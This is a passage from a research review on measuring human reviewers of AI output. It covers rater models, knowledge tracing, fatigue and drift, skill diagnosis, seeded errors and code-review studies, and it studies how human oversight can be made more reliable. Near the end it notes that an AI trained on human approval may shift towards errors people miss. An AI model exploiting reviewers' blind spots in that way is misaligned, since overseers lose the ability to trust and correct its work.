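A Dawid-Skene matrix describes a rater's performance on all flaws together. In the example with obvious and subtle flaws, even the true overall catch rate of 55% is far from the rates of 90% for obvious flaws and 20% for subtle ones. A learner model would estimate the two rates separately, provided that someone had listed the kinds of flaw and labelled the test items accordingly. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension of Dawid-Skene called GLAD, in which the chance of a correct verdict depends on the rater's ability and the item's difficulty. But GLAD gives each rater only one ability, so it has the same limitation as the single score in item response theory. The Rasch model also uses a single number for each rater's severity, although Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that raters' severity and centrality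 varied with the source of the summaries.

The standard versions also ignore the order of the verdicts, as Performance Factors Analysis does. Unlike Bayesian knowledge tracing, they cannot distinguish a reviewer who has improved from one who caught half the flaws all along.

Knowledge tracing has no term for a reviewer's severity, so if a firm tested its reviewers only on planted flaws, someone who rejected everything would appear to have mastered every skill. A learner model for reviewers would need test items without flaws as well as flawed ones, and a way to represent each reviewer's threshold for rejecting an item.

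## Overseers who learn, tire or change their standards

Knowledge tracing assumes that people change, unlike the standard rater models, which treat them as fixed. Modelling change requires extra parameters and more data to estimate them. If a reviewer's competence stays the same for months, a firm can estimate it from the share of planted errors the reviewer has caught so far, and a tracing model will mostly add noise.

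### Four kinds of change

*Learning* is a lasting improvement in telling flawed outputs from sound ones. *Fatigue* is a decline that builds with time on the task and lifts after rest. *Drift of standards* is a lasting change in a person's threshold for rejecting outputs, without a change in sensitivity. A *passing state*, such as distraction or stress, affects verdicts temporarily and has no fixed relation to time on the task.

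The table shows the pattern each would leave for an invented reviewer.

| | Flawed outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 10% | – |
| After learning | 85% | 10% | Persists after a break |
| When tired | 50% | 10% | Worsens during a session, recovers after rest |
| After drifting towards leniency | 50% | 3.5% | Persists after a break |
| In a passing state | Up or down | Up or down | Comes and goes |

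If the firm tests only with flawed outputs, the tired reviewer and the lenient one look the same. Testing with sound outputs too distinguishes them, because sensitivity (d′) falls from 1.8 to 1.3 in the tired reviewer but stays at 1.8 in the lenient one. In practice, though, a tired reviewer may stop reading and approve everything. That lowers the rejection rates for both flawed and sound outputs, so the timing is then the better clue.

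Tired raters may also give the same label repeatedly. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured how many times in a row each of three annotators gave the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches. Two annotators showed a consistent increase, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where their long runs became more common. Run length is a weaker sign of fatigue in people who review mostly sound work, since a diligent reviewer who rightly approves 95% of outputs will approve 20 in a row on average.

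Researchers can check whether raters' standards drift by repeating items they have already judged, without telling them. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which uses of antithesis in research papers annoyed them. One of them marked 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch, on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so this annotator probably returned with a stricter standard rather than growing more irritable while labelling. On 80 hidden repeats, the same annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none back, which could easily be chance.

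An apparent change in an AI can come from a change in who reviews it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) analyses scores that human reviewers gave an AI agent over successive fortnights. Differences between fortnights, which include everything that changed about the agent, explained 1.4% of the variation in scores. Adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. The paper recommends giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer the same across all batches.

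One person can show several kinds of change in a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines a public data set in which crowd workers each labelled 200 images in sequence, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One worker's accuracy changed abruptly. Another improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The researchers picked these workers to illustrate drift, so the examples don't show how common it is.

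Classic Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) would give a wrong estimate after such a decline, because learning is the only change it allows. Suppose six correct accept-or-reject verdicts have raised the estimated probability that a reviewer has the skill to 0.96. With the guess rate of 0.5 and slip rate of 0.1 used earlier, and ignoring learning, two lapses at the end of a long day lower it to 0.49. A better model would keep the skill estimate and raise the slip rate late in the session. *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd* (2019) does something similar for crowd labels, using a model that lets each worker's attention vary over time and estimates how many tasks suit each worker. The model improved the combined labels on three real data sets and one partly simulated one.

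### Choosing annotators while training them

The closest direct application of knowledge tracing to raters is by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation*. They wanted to pick the best few annotators from a pool for an unfamiliar task, using a limited number of gold items. The annotators see the correct answers after each batch, so the gold items also teach them. An annotator who starts badly but learns fast may therefore be a better choice than one who starts well.

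Their method makes two estimates for each worker. The first uses the worker's record on other tasks. It assumes that accuracies across tasks follow a multivariate normal distribution, which has a mean and a spread for each task and a correlation for each pair of tasks. With a single earlier task, the expected accuracy on the new one is

μ(new) + r × [σ(new) / σ(old)] × [h − μ(old)]

where h is the worker's accuracy on the earlier task, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across workers, and r is the correlation. In one of their data sets, workers averaged 70% at recognising elephants, with a standard deviation of 22 points, and 55% at recognising petunias, with a standard deviation of 17. The estimated correlation was 0.65. A worker who scored 92% on elephants should therefore score about 66% on petunias. The full method uses three earlier tasks and updates the means, spreads and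 correlations after each round of training questions.

The second estimate concerns learning. Sun and colleagues take the Rasch curve from item response theory and let ability grow with practice:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α ln(K + 1) − β))

K is the number of training questions the worker has had on the task, α is how fast the worker learns, and β is the task's difficulty. With β set to 0 for the new task, everyone starts at 50%, the chance rate on a yes-or-no question. A worker with an α of 0.5 reaches 77% after 10 questions and 85% after 30, while one with an α of 0.2 reaches only 62% and 67%. The software chooses the α that best fits the worker's accuracy on the earlier tasks and the first estimate from each round so far. It then ranks workers by their predicted accuracy after the current round's training.

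After each round, the method drops the lower-ranked half of the workers and divides the same total number of questions among those who remain. With 27 workers and 7 places, there are two rounds. Everyone answers 10 questions, and then the top 14 answer about 20 more each.

Sun and colleagues recruited 27 volunteers for the petunia task and 35 for a second task, which was to recognise Lenten roses. The table shows the accuracy of the selected workers on new questions.

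| Method of selection | Petunias | Lenten roses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of questions, most accurate workers chosen | 76.4% | 95.6% |
| Halving by accuracy | 77.1% | 94.4% |
| Regression on earlier tasks | 77.1% | 93.6% |
| Halving with the cross-task estimate | 78.1% | 95.0% |
| Halving with both estimates | 79.8% | 96.1% |
| Best possible choice | 91.4% | 100% |

The full method scored highest on both tasks, beating the best simple alternative by 2.7 and 0.5 points. The learning estimate alone added 1.7 and 1.1 points, relative gains of 2.2% and 1.2%. With seven workers and at most 30 test questions each, 1.7 points is no more than four answers. The method also beat the best simple alternative on four simulated data sets, by 0.5 to 5 points, but the simulated workers followed the same learning curve that the method assumes.

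The learning estimate is also a limited form of knowledge tracing. Because everyone starts at 50%, the curve cannot distinguish someone who already knew petunias from someone who learned quickly. BKT has separate parameters for prior knowledge and learning rate. If we take the published formulas literally, a worker's own answers in training affect that worker's estimate only through the group's means, spreads and correlations, so two workers with the same earlier record would get the same estimate even if one recognised every petunia in training and the other none.

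Training had a much larger effect than the choice of method. After ten questions with answers, average accuracy across all workers rose from 55% to 79% on one task and from 65% to 85% on the other. Sun and colleagues calculate that, if training and real questions cost the same, training pays for itself once a worker answers 2.3 real questions per training question on the first task, or 3.3 on the second. A firm that can use a few planted errors for training might gain more by showing reviewers the answers than by modelling which reviewers will learn fastest.

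### Tracing people who learn to classify images

In *Visual Knowledge Tracing*, Kondapaneni, Perona and Mac Aodha (2022) tried to predict each answer learners gave, including wrong answers. They recruited 150 people for each of three tasks: telling apart five species of butterfly, sorting retina scans into two diseases and normal eyes, and sorting artificial objects called Greebles by body length and colour. Each person classified 30 images with feedback and then 15 without. Their tracing models combine a network that extracts visual features with a recurrent network that reads the person's earlier images and answers. Unlike standard knowledge tracing, these models can predict answers for images that no one in the training data has seen.

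The researchers compared these recurrent models with a static one that treats all learners alike and never changes. For people whose records were not used in training, the recurrent models scored about 8 points higher in average precision on butterflies and 6 points higher on retina scans. On Greebles, where people learned least, the static model scored about 3 points higher. Kondapaneni and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, because the recurrent models were more flexible than they needed to be to describe so little learning.

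This comparison favours tracing because the recurrent models, unlike the static model, also receive the correct label for the image on which they are predicting a learner's answer. Their performance drops a lot without it, and there may be no such label for the work of advanced AI. The static model also gives every learner the same ability, so some of the recurrent models' lead could come from lasting differences between people. A fairer test of whether tracing *change* helps would include a model with a fixed ability for each person.

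### Do raters change?

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017), the largest study of this question, found almost no change in workers' accuracy over time. It covered about nine million pieces of work by people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other people's questions and answers. Among those who did at least 100 tasks, average accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% on descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% on questions, and from 88.1% to 89.0% on checking. The checkers also became about 25% faster.

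Hata and colleagues then tested whether workers were only doing enough to get paid. They randomly assigned 1,134 people to a checking task that required either 96% or 70% accuracy on gold items, and told only some of them their current rating. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group. The requirement mostly affected who stayed. Of the 267 workers who needed 96% and could see their rating, 200 stopped once it fell below that level. If struggling workers leave, those who remain for months will look steadier than workers in general.

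This stability makes accuracy easy to predict. For people who wrote questions for at least 200 tasks, Hata and colleagues predicted accuracy on the last tenth of each person's work. Predicting the group average for everyone gave an average error of 6.9 points. Using each person's average on their first five tasks cut the error to 3.4 points. An S-shaped curve that allows for early change did slightly worse, at 3.7. When both methods used the first 200 tasks instead, the curve did better, with an error of 1.4 points compared with 3.0 for the simple average.

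The prediction from those five tasks actually rests on about 70 scored items, because each task required 14 questions with answers. The curve's later advantage may also be overstated, because for anyone who did fewer than about 220 tasks, the first 200 include some of the work that the model is supposed to predict. Still, the study that best supports a simple average also suggests that a model of change can predict better once there are enough data.

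Workers' accuracy looks less stable in other crowd data. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024) reports that on a commercial platform, some workers' accuracy on one set of tasks differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 points. For two workers with over 50,000 labels each, accuracy on neighbouring sets had a correlation above 0.3, so the variation was not all random. It could still reflect the difficulty of the tasks rather than changes in the workers, if hard sets tended to arrive together.

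*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators improved with practice, especially the experts. The 25 annotators read AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. They marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, the speaker used, and listed the speaker's intentions, the teenager's reactions and the possible consequences. Each annotator labelled the same 30 texts before and after working through about 175 others. The psychologists and communication experts listed 3.27 consequences per text the second time, up from 2.28, while the parents, teachers and adolescents stayed at about 2.5. Overall, annotators took 5.9 minutes per text instead of 6.6 and felt more competent.

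A longer list of consequences is not necessarily better, and the study had no gold answers to check the lists against. Agreement on techniques rose only from 0.319 to 0.327 (where 1 is perfect), which could be chance. More direct evidence comes from a language model that learned the task from 30 of the annotators' texts. Its labels on the main set of texts matched the annotators' slightly better when the 30 examples had second-round labels instead of first-round labels (an overlap of 0.536 against 0.521). But the same annotators had labelled the main set, so the match would also have improved if they had merely settled into shared habits, which a calibration session after the first round may have encouraged. The results fit both learning and a drift in standards.

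Examples do not always help. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) asked seven computer science graduate students to predict, in 60 cases, whether an AI model would answer a harmful request safely. The students saw the request and the model's written reasoning about it. They were scored by F1, which combines the share of safe answers a person finds with the share of "safe" predictions that are right, and where 1 is perfect. Those who had received 100 labelled examples scored 0.52, and those without examples scored 0.57. The group with examples also agreed less, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.29 against 0.50.

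With seven people, the gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. One reason is that some participants hardly used the examples. The text may also have contained little to learn from. One participant studied the examples for over an hour and still found no consistent strategy. GPT-4.1, which received the same 100 examples, did worse than a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. If the visible reasoning is a poor guide to the answer, practice at reading it will not make someone a competent overseer.

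These findings conflict less than they appear to. The Mechanical Turk workers judged facts they already knew, such as whether zebras have stripes, and most of them got no lessons. Sun and colleagues' volunteers had to learn an unfamiliar flower, with clear visual cues and the right answers after each batch. The graduate students also got the right answers, but perhaps had no usable cue. People seem to improve when they have something to learn, can see it in the evidence in front of them, and are told when they are wrong. Reviewers of AI output often lack that feedback, because the errors they miss in ordinary work usually go undiscovered.

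### Rater state in preference data

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider changes unrelated to skill. They define a *rater state shift* as a sustained change in a rater's emotions, attention or self-control that arises from working conditions and wider pressures. If the shift affects which answer the rater picks, the label reflects the rater's state as well as the quality of the answers. They hypothesize that raters under strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation.

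Suppose 20% of labels come from raters in such a state, who are therefore 15 points more likely to pick the validating answer. The overall preference for that answer rises by 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. The reward model then scores it higher by ln(0.53 / 0.47) = 0.12. In an idealised version of the final training stage, the odds that the language model gives the validating answer rise by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting point. With a λ of 0.1, the odds more than triple. These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

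As with other shared biases, hiring more raters does not remove the 3 points if the same share of them is in the shifted state. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and shift together within each group with a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present an audit framework and have no rater data yet. The public evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from preference ranking. One of their five predictions is directly about raters: the longer raters work with distressing content, the more they should prefer unconditional validation. The other four are about models' outputs, for example that validation should be strongest in answers to distressed users. Confirming those four would be weak evidence about raters, because a company may have wanted its model to behave that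 way. The proposed pilot study would test only whether the measures of output style work.

Testing the hypothesis properly would require records that preference data usually lack. Besides the choice itself, such data often include a time and sometimes an identifier for the rater. Ghafouri and colleagues, who analysed the inconsistent PRISM ratings, add in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the most widely used data sets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice. To separate a passing state from learning, fatigue and drift, developers would have to record:

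- who made each judgement, and when;
- hours worked, breaks, workload and access to support;
- what the rater had seen before, including distressing material, and which other kinds of task the rater had done;
- changes to the instructions and to the AI model;
- repeated judgements of the same items, and some gold items.

### When tracing should beat an average

A rough calculation shows how much a reviewer has to change before the change is worth modelling. Suppose the reviewer's catch rate jumps by Δ halfway through n planted errors. The average over all n misses the current rate by Δ/2. An average over the later half has no such bias, but twice the sampling variance. The later half gives the smaller expected squared error if

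Δ > 2√[p(1 − p) / n]

where p is the catch rate. With p near 70%, the jump has to exceed 29 points if the firm has 10 planted errors per reviewer, 13 points if it has 50, and 6.5 points if it has 200. Individual workers in Hata and colleagues' study changed by about 3 points, which would be worth tracking only with more than 900 planted errors each. A jump of 24 points, like the one in the petunia task, would be worth tracking with 15.

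A tracing model can improve on this rule because it learns from other people's records how people usually change. It then needs less data on each new reviewer, if new reviewers change in much the same way. Sun and colleagues' small gains and the Greebles result suggest that the advantage is modest at best when data are scarce or people learn little.

Learning during a test also distorts the usual check of whether the test is long enough, which compares people's scores on its two halves. Someone who learns between the halves will look inconsistent. *Learning-Aware Reliability Estimation for Tutor Skill Assessment Using Large Language Models* (Borchers, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this with a Rasch model, using data on 985 human tutors in training. As few as 14 written answers gave a reliability above 0.7, a common minimum. Written answers were more reliable than multiple-choice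 ones (0.73 against 0.65).

A firm should expect knowledge tracing to help mainly with new reviewers, or after a new AI release introduces errors that nobody has seen before, and only if reviewers find out what they missed. For experienced reviewers who get no feedback, the share of planted errors they catch, tracked separately for each kind of error, will probably work as well. A new release can suddenly lower a reviewer's catch rate even though the reviewer has forgotten nothing, and both methods will overrate that reviewer until the firm has planted some of the new errors.

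## Blind spots as missing skills and wrong rules

A reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors may find nearly every fabricated citation but almost no misused statistics, so a manager needs to know which kinds of error each reviewer misses and, if possible, why.

### What counts as a blind spot

A *blind spot* is a class of errors that an overseer reliably fails to notice even though the evidence is available. In signal detection theory, this means the overseer's sensitivity (d′) is near zero for that class, so they reject outputs with the error about as often as they reject sound ones. Overseers also miss errors for other reasons, which produce different patterns.

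| Reason for the miss | Pattern over many outputs | Result of a follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spot | Misses concentrate in one class of error | The reviewer misses fresh examples too |
| Random lapse | Misses scatter across classes | The reviewer usually catches the error on a second look |
| Lenient threshold | The reviewer rejects fewer outputs of every kind, including sound ones | The reviewer can name the flaw but considers it acceptable |
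| Missing observation | Everyone with the same material misses the error | The reviewer catches it after receiving the missing material |

A reviewer can also be lenient about a single class of flaw, like the one who saw the mismatched reference and approved the report anyway. To distinguish this leniency from a blind spot, the firm has to ask reviewers to list every flaw they notice, including those they would let pass.

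### Skill-by-item tables and the DINA rule

Psychometricians locate gaps in knowledge with *cognitive diagnosis models*. These models start from a table called the Q-matrix, which has a row for each test item and a column for each skill. A 1 means the item requires the skill. The model uses a person's answers to infer which skills they have and which they lack, whereas standard item response theory gives them a single score.

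The basic model is DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". Let Γ be 1 if the person has every skill that the item requires and 0 if even one is missing. In the notation of *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018), with the item's slip probability s and guess probability g,

P(right) = (1 − s)^Γ × g^(1 − Γ)

In the DINA model, the probability of a correct answer is 1 − s for someone with all the required skills and g for everyone else, where s is the slip probability and g is the guess probability. A person who lacks one of three required skills therefore does no better than a person who lacks all three. Slip and guess mean the same as in Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), but DINA has no learning parameter, so it describes a person at one moment.

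The table below is a small Q-matrix for reviewers of AI-written reports, with the results of one invented reviewer.

| Planted error | Logic | Citations | Statistics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A conclusion that contradicts the report's own findings | 1 | 0 | 0 | Caught |
| A reference to a paper that does not exist | 0 | 1 | 0 | Caught |
| A standard error presented as a standard deviation | 0 | 0 | 1 | Missed |
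| A causal claim based only on a correlation | 1 | 0 | 1 | Missed |
| An invented significance test attributed to a real paper | 0 | 1 | 1 | Missed |

All three misses involve statistics. Suppose the reviewer had to write down what was wrong, so that s and g are both 0.1, and that the eight possible profiles are equally likely at the start. DINA assumes that answers are independent for people with the same profile, as *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (2017) explains, so we can multiply the probabilities. Someone who lacks only statistics produces this pattern with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59. Someone with all three skills would have to slip three times, which has probability 0.9² × 0.1³ = 0.0008. Comparing all eight profiles gives a 99.6% chance that the reviewer lacks statistics and an 81% chance that statistics is the only skill missing.

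If the reviewer only had to accept or reject, with a guess probability of 0.5, the same results would still give a 95% chance that the reviewer lacks the statistics skill. But the two catches could easily be luck, so the chance that the reviewer has the logic skill would be only 63%.

The choice of items also affects the diagnosis. If the firm had planted only the causal claim and the invented test, missing both could equally mean a lack of statistics or a lack of both other skills. *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024), which applied DINA to three physics tests, warns that wrong entries in such a table may also produce incorrect diagnoses. It used students' answers to look for them.

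The "and" rule may be wrong for some tasks. In *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues Using LLMs*, Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2025) predicted students' answers better by averaging their estimated mastery of the required skills than by multiplying the estimates, and multiplying is closer to DINA. For reviewers, the rule fails when a report contains both a fabricated reference and a misused statistic, because the skill to spot either error is enough to reject the report. A firm can avoid this by planting one error per report or by asking reviewers to name each error they find.

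### Catalogues of wrong rules

Someone who makes mistakes may be following a rule consistently, but the wrong one. The table shows three wrong rules for subtraction.

| Rule | 67 − 23 | 52 − 18 | 50 − 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct procedure | 44 | 34 | 32 |
| Always take the smaller digit from the larger | 44 | 46 | 48 |
| Borrow, but leave the tens digit unchanged | 44 | 44 | 42 |
| Treat 0 minus anything as 0 | 44 | 34 | 40 |

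Every rule gives the right answer to the first problem, so the answer doesn't show which rule a student used. On the last problem, each of the four rules gives a different answer, so the teacher can identify the rule if they look at the answer itself and not only at whether it is right.

In the late 1970s, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton built a program called BUGGY to make this kind of diagnosis. Brown and VanLehn report that BUGGY and its successor, DEBUGGY, analysed the work of thousands of students and led to an extensive catalogue of subtraction "bugs", which are precisely defined wrong procedures. The programs explained each student's errors as a combination of bugs from the catalogue, so they could not explain errors caused by a bug that was not in it. Orey and Burton report in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (1992) that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed with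 about half of the children they analysed.

Researchers still build such catalogues. *MalruleLib* (2026) encodes wrong rules from mathematics education as runnable programs and records how common each one is, what may cause it and how to correct it. It describes misconceptions as remarkably stable, which suggests that people will not lose them just by seeing more examples. The failures Orey and Burton report could mean that the catalogues were incomplete, or that many children follow no stable rule.

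Cognitive tutors mostly did not diagnose misconceptions, and neither of BKT's two states represents a wrong rule. The next table uses three invented reviewers to show why this matters. The first compares the linked paper with the reference, the second accepts everything, and the third believes that a working link proves a reference is real.

| Reference | Compares titles | Accepts everything | Trusts working links |
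|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, working link | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Genuine, dead link | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Fabricated, dead link | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Fabricated, link to another paper | Reject | Accept | Accept |

The reviewer who accepts everything and the one who trusts links both judge two of the four references correctly. A model cannot distinguish them from that score alone, although the first needs to start checking references and the second needs to stop relying on links. The genuine reference with a dead link exposes the wrong rule, because the reviewer who trusts links rejects it, but a firm that planted only fabrications would not include that reference.

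### Finding the skills

Most kinds of review have no existing list of skills. Moore, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Generation and Tagging of Knowledge Components from Multiple-Choice Questions*, describe two ways such a list is usually made for a course. Experts study the exercises and write down what each one requires, or researchers watch people work and ask them to explain their thinking. Both methods are slow, and experts have blind spots about what beginners find difficult. An experienced reviewer might write "check the references" and leave out the step of comparing titles.

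Software can instead infer the skills from the pattern of answers. *Theory of self-learning Q-matrix* (2010) develops the mathematics for doing this under DINA. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* shows, in tests on simulated students, that this works less well as the number of skills grows. The model could find at most 19 complete skills. It recovered about half of that number when the data contained 25 skills and about a third when they contained 50. The conditions were favourable, with ten problems per skill, practice on one skill at a time, and information about the content of each problem. Combining data with human judgement may work better. Moore and colleagues cite a study in which a skill list refined in this way let students reach mastery 26% faster.

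A language model can also read each item and name the skill it requires. Moore and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 80 chemistry questions and 80 questions from a master's course on e-learning. With the better of two prompts, its label matched the course designers' label for 56% of the chemistry questions and 35% of the e-learning questions. For each mismatch, three experts in the subject compared the two labels without knowing which was GPT-4's. The majority preferred GPT-4's label in 23 of 35 chemistry cases and 32 of 52 e-learning cases. These add up to 55 of 87, though the paper gives the total as 57. Moore and colleagues suggest that the experts may have preferred GPT-4's labels partly because they were longer and easier to read.

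For diagnosis, it matters more that items requiring the same skill get the same label. Each skill in the data had two questions, and GPT-4 matched the designers' label on both for only 15 of the 40 chemistry skills and 7 of the 40 e-learning skills. When it sorted the questions into groups instead, it put the two questions together for 65% of the chemistry skills and 17.5% of the e-learning skills. Wang, Lin and Koedinger (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Identifying Knowledge Components*, also criticise the approach for wording a label several ways where a teacher would use one. If a firm's software used three labels for fabricated references, each label would have only a third of the evidence.

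Ozyurt, Feuerriegel and Sachan (2024) reported more favourable results in *Automated Knowledge Concept Annotation and Question Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing*. They had a language model solve each mathematics problem step by step before naming the skills. Seven experts compared the resulting labels with the original ones for 100 questions and preferred the originals only 5% of the time. The full method improved the AUC of all 15 knowledge tracing models tested, on both data sets, mostly by 1% to 7%. However, it also gave those models a numerical representation of each question's text, so the labels account for only part of the improvement.

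Good skill labels do not help if there are too many of them for the data. Scarlatos and colleagues had GPT-4o label tutoring dialogues with skills from the American school curriculum, and teachers rated its labels 3.28 out of 4 on average. One set of dialogues had 164 skills but only 623 scored answers. Many answers involved more than one skill, so each skill had about seven. BKT's AUC on this set was 0.53, barely better than chance. It was 0.64 on a larger set with about 210 answers per skill, though a language model simulated the students. A firm with few verdicts would do better with five broad skills than with fifty narrow ones, even if the narrow ones describe the work more accurately.

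### Seeded errors and airport screening

A firm that has a list of skills can plant errors to test each one. This is called *seeding*. Airports routinely test their security staff in a similar way. While a screener inspects the X-ray of a passenger's bag, software sometimes adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the threat was fictional.

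Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, 2025) analysed 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They calculated how many threats a screener has to see before their catch rate is a reliable score. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Reaching 0.7, the usual minimum, took an average of 125 threats per screener. If a score has consequences for the screener, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 threats, and ideally above 0.9, which took 481.

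The number of threats required for 0.7 doubled, from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. As average catch rates rose, more screeners came close to a perfect score and the differences between them shrank. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise the images, because the airport replaced as few as 10% of them each year. A firm would also have to keep replacing its seeded errors, because its reviewers might come to recognise them.

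The airport also had people try to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of the items in 1,184 such tests. Those who caught more fictional threats also did better on these tests, with the odds of finding the real item almost 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in their catch rate. But screeners caught a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items, so the fictional ones are better for comparing screeners than for predicting how many real threats they will stop. The data also didn't include false alarms, so a screener who flagged everything would have scored very well.

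### How many seeded errors a firm needs

The airport figures are for one overall score per person, while a profile of skills requires a sample for each skill. If a reviewer's true catch rate for one kind of error is 0.8, then 20 seeded items estimate it with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.09

This gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.62 to 0.98. Measuring ten skills this precisely takes 200 items per reviewer. If the firm seeded items at the airport's rate of 2.9%, each reviewer would have to judge about 6,900 outputs to reach 200 items. Twenty items are also too few for ranking people. Under Buser and colleagues' formula, 20 of the airport's threats would give a reliability of only 0.27.

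Finding a blind spot takes fewer items than measuring a catch rate, because reviewers with a skill catch far more of the relevant errors than reviewers without it. Suppose reviewers with the skill catch 80% of these errors and reviewers with a blind spot catch 10%. If the firm seeds five errors for each skill and flags anyone who catches at most one, it will wrongly flag 0.7% of the reviewers who have the skill and miss 8% of those with the blind spot. Testing ten skills this way takes 50 items per reviewer, and the firm can save longer tests for the skills it has flagged.

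### Bugs planted for human reviewers

Experiments on code review show that reviewers often miss errors they can find. In *Less is More* (2022), 150 people, most of them working software engineers, reviewed a piece of code with two planted security flaws. One flaw wrote users' passwords to an error log, and the other relied on an outdated method of scrambling passwords. Of the 33 reviewers who weren't told to look for security problems, 1 (3%) found the first flaw and 7 (21%) found the second. Among those who were told to, 46% found the first and 62% found the second. Adding a checklist made no clear difference. The one uninstructed reviewer who noticed the passwords worked at a bank that sent staff warnings about this mistake.

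Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, used a second review to distinguish people who hadn't looked for a security flaw from those who didn't know how to recognise it. Each of 146 participants, mostly developers, reviewed code with one of two flaws. One was SQL injection, where the program pastes a user's text straight into a database command, so the user can add other commands. The other was a failure to check an amount, which lets a user gain by entering a negative number. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a security flaw, without naming it, and let them look again.

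| | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (80 people) | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| Unchecked amount (66 people) | 21% | 11% | 68% |

People who found the flaw only after the warning evidently had the skill but had not used it, so a reminder would help them. Many of those who never found it probably need training. This division is not exact, because eight people who missed the unchecked amount said they had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same code for the security flaw.

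The study also shows how a sensible skill list can mislead. An expert might well have listed finding SQL injection and finding the unchecked amount as one skill, because both flaws come from failing to check a user's input and programmers prevent them in a similar way. Yet people were three times as likely to find SQL injection, a textbook example, as the unchecked amount. A firm that tested its reviewers only with planted SQL injection flaws would greatly overestimate how well they spot missing input checks.

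Planted errors in AI-written work are closer to what overseers face. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but caught far fewer of the bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a version of the model trained to criticise code. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They did not test these causes separately.

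They also compared the planted bugs with bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and a rater had caught. The planted bugs were harder to spot and more serious on average, contrary to the usual worry that planted errors are too easy. But the comparison leaves out ChatGPT's own bugs that no rater caught. Any collection of errors found in ordinary review likewise leaves out the errors reviewers missed, which are the ones that would reveal a blind spot.

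### Blind spots that nobody has named

A firm can seed only the errors that someone has thought of. A reviewer who catches every seeded error of ten kinds may still miss an eleventh, and the results of Braz and colleagues suggest that skill at catching one error does not reliably carry over even to a closely related one. Listing every kind of error is hard even for a narrow skill. Researchers had studied subtraction in thousands of children, and the subtraction programs still could not diagnose about half of their cases. Reviewing AI output is a much broader skill, and an AI system trained on human approval may shift towards whatever errors people miss.

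This objection limits what any seeded test can establish, but a firm can lengthen its list in several ways. One is to predict wrong rules before anyone observes them. Brown and VanLehn tried this for arithmetic with repair theory, which starts from a procedure and predicts the bugs that people learning it will develop. In repair theory, people who get stuck improvise a way to continue, so a firm could ask where its reviewers get stuck. If a cited paper is behind a paywall, for example, some reviewers may accept the abstract as proof of a claim that appears only in the full text. The firm can add a seeded test for that mistake without waiting for a reviewer to make it.

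AI critics can also find errors that people have missed. CriticGPT identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, and most of those tasks did not involve code. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, so a person has to confirm each error before the firm names its type and seeds it. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human code reviewers with AI, concedes that models from one family may overlook the same flaws they tend to write, and recommends using several different models as reviewers. An error that one human reviewer catches can also become a test for the others, but comparing reviewers cannot uncover errors that all of them miss.

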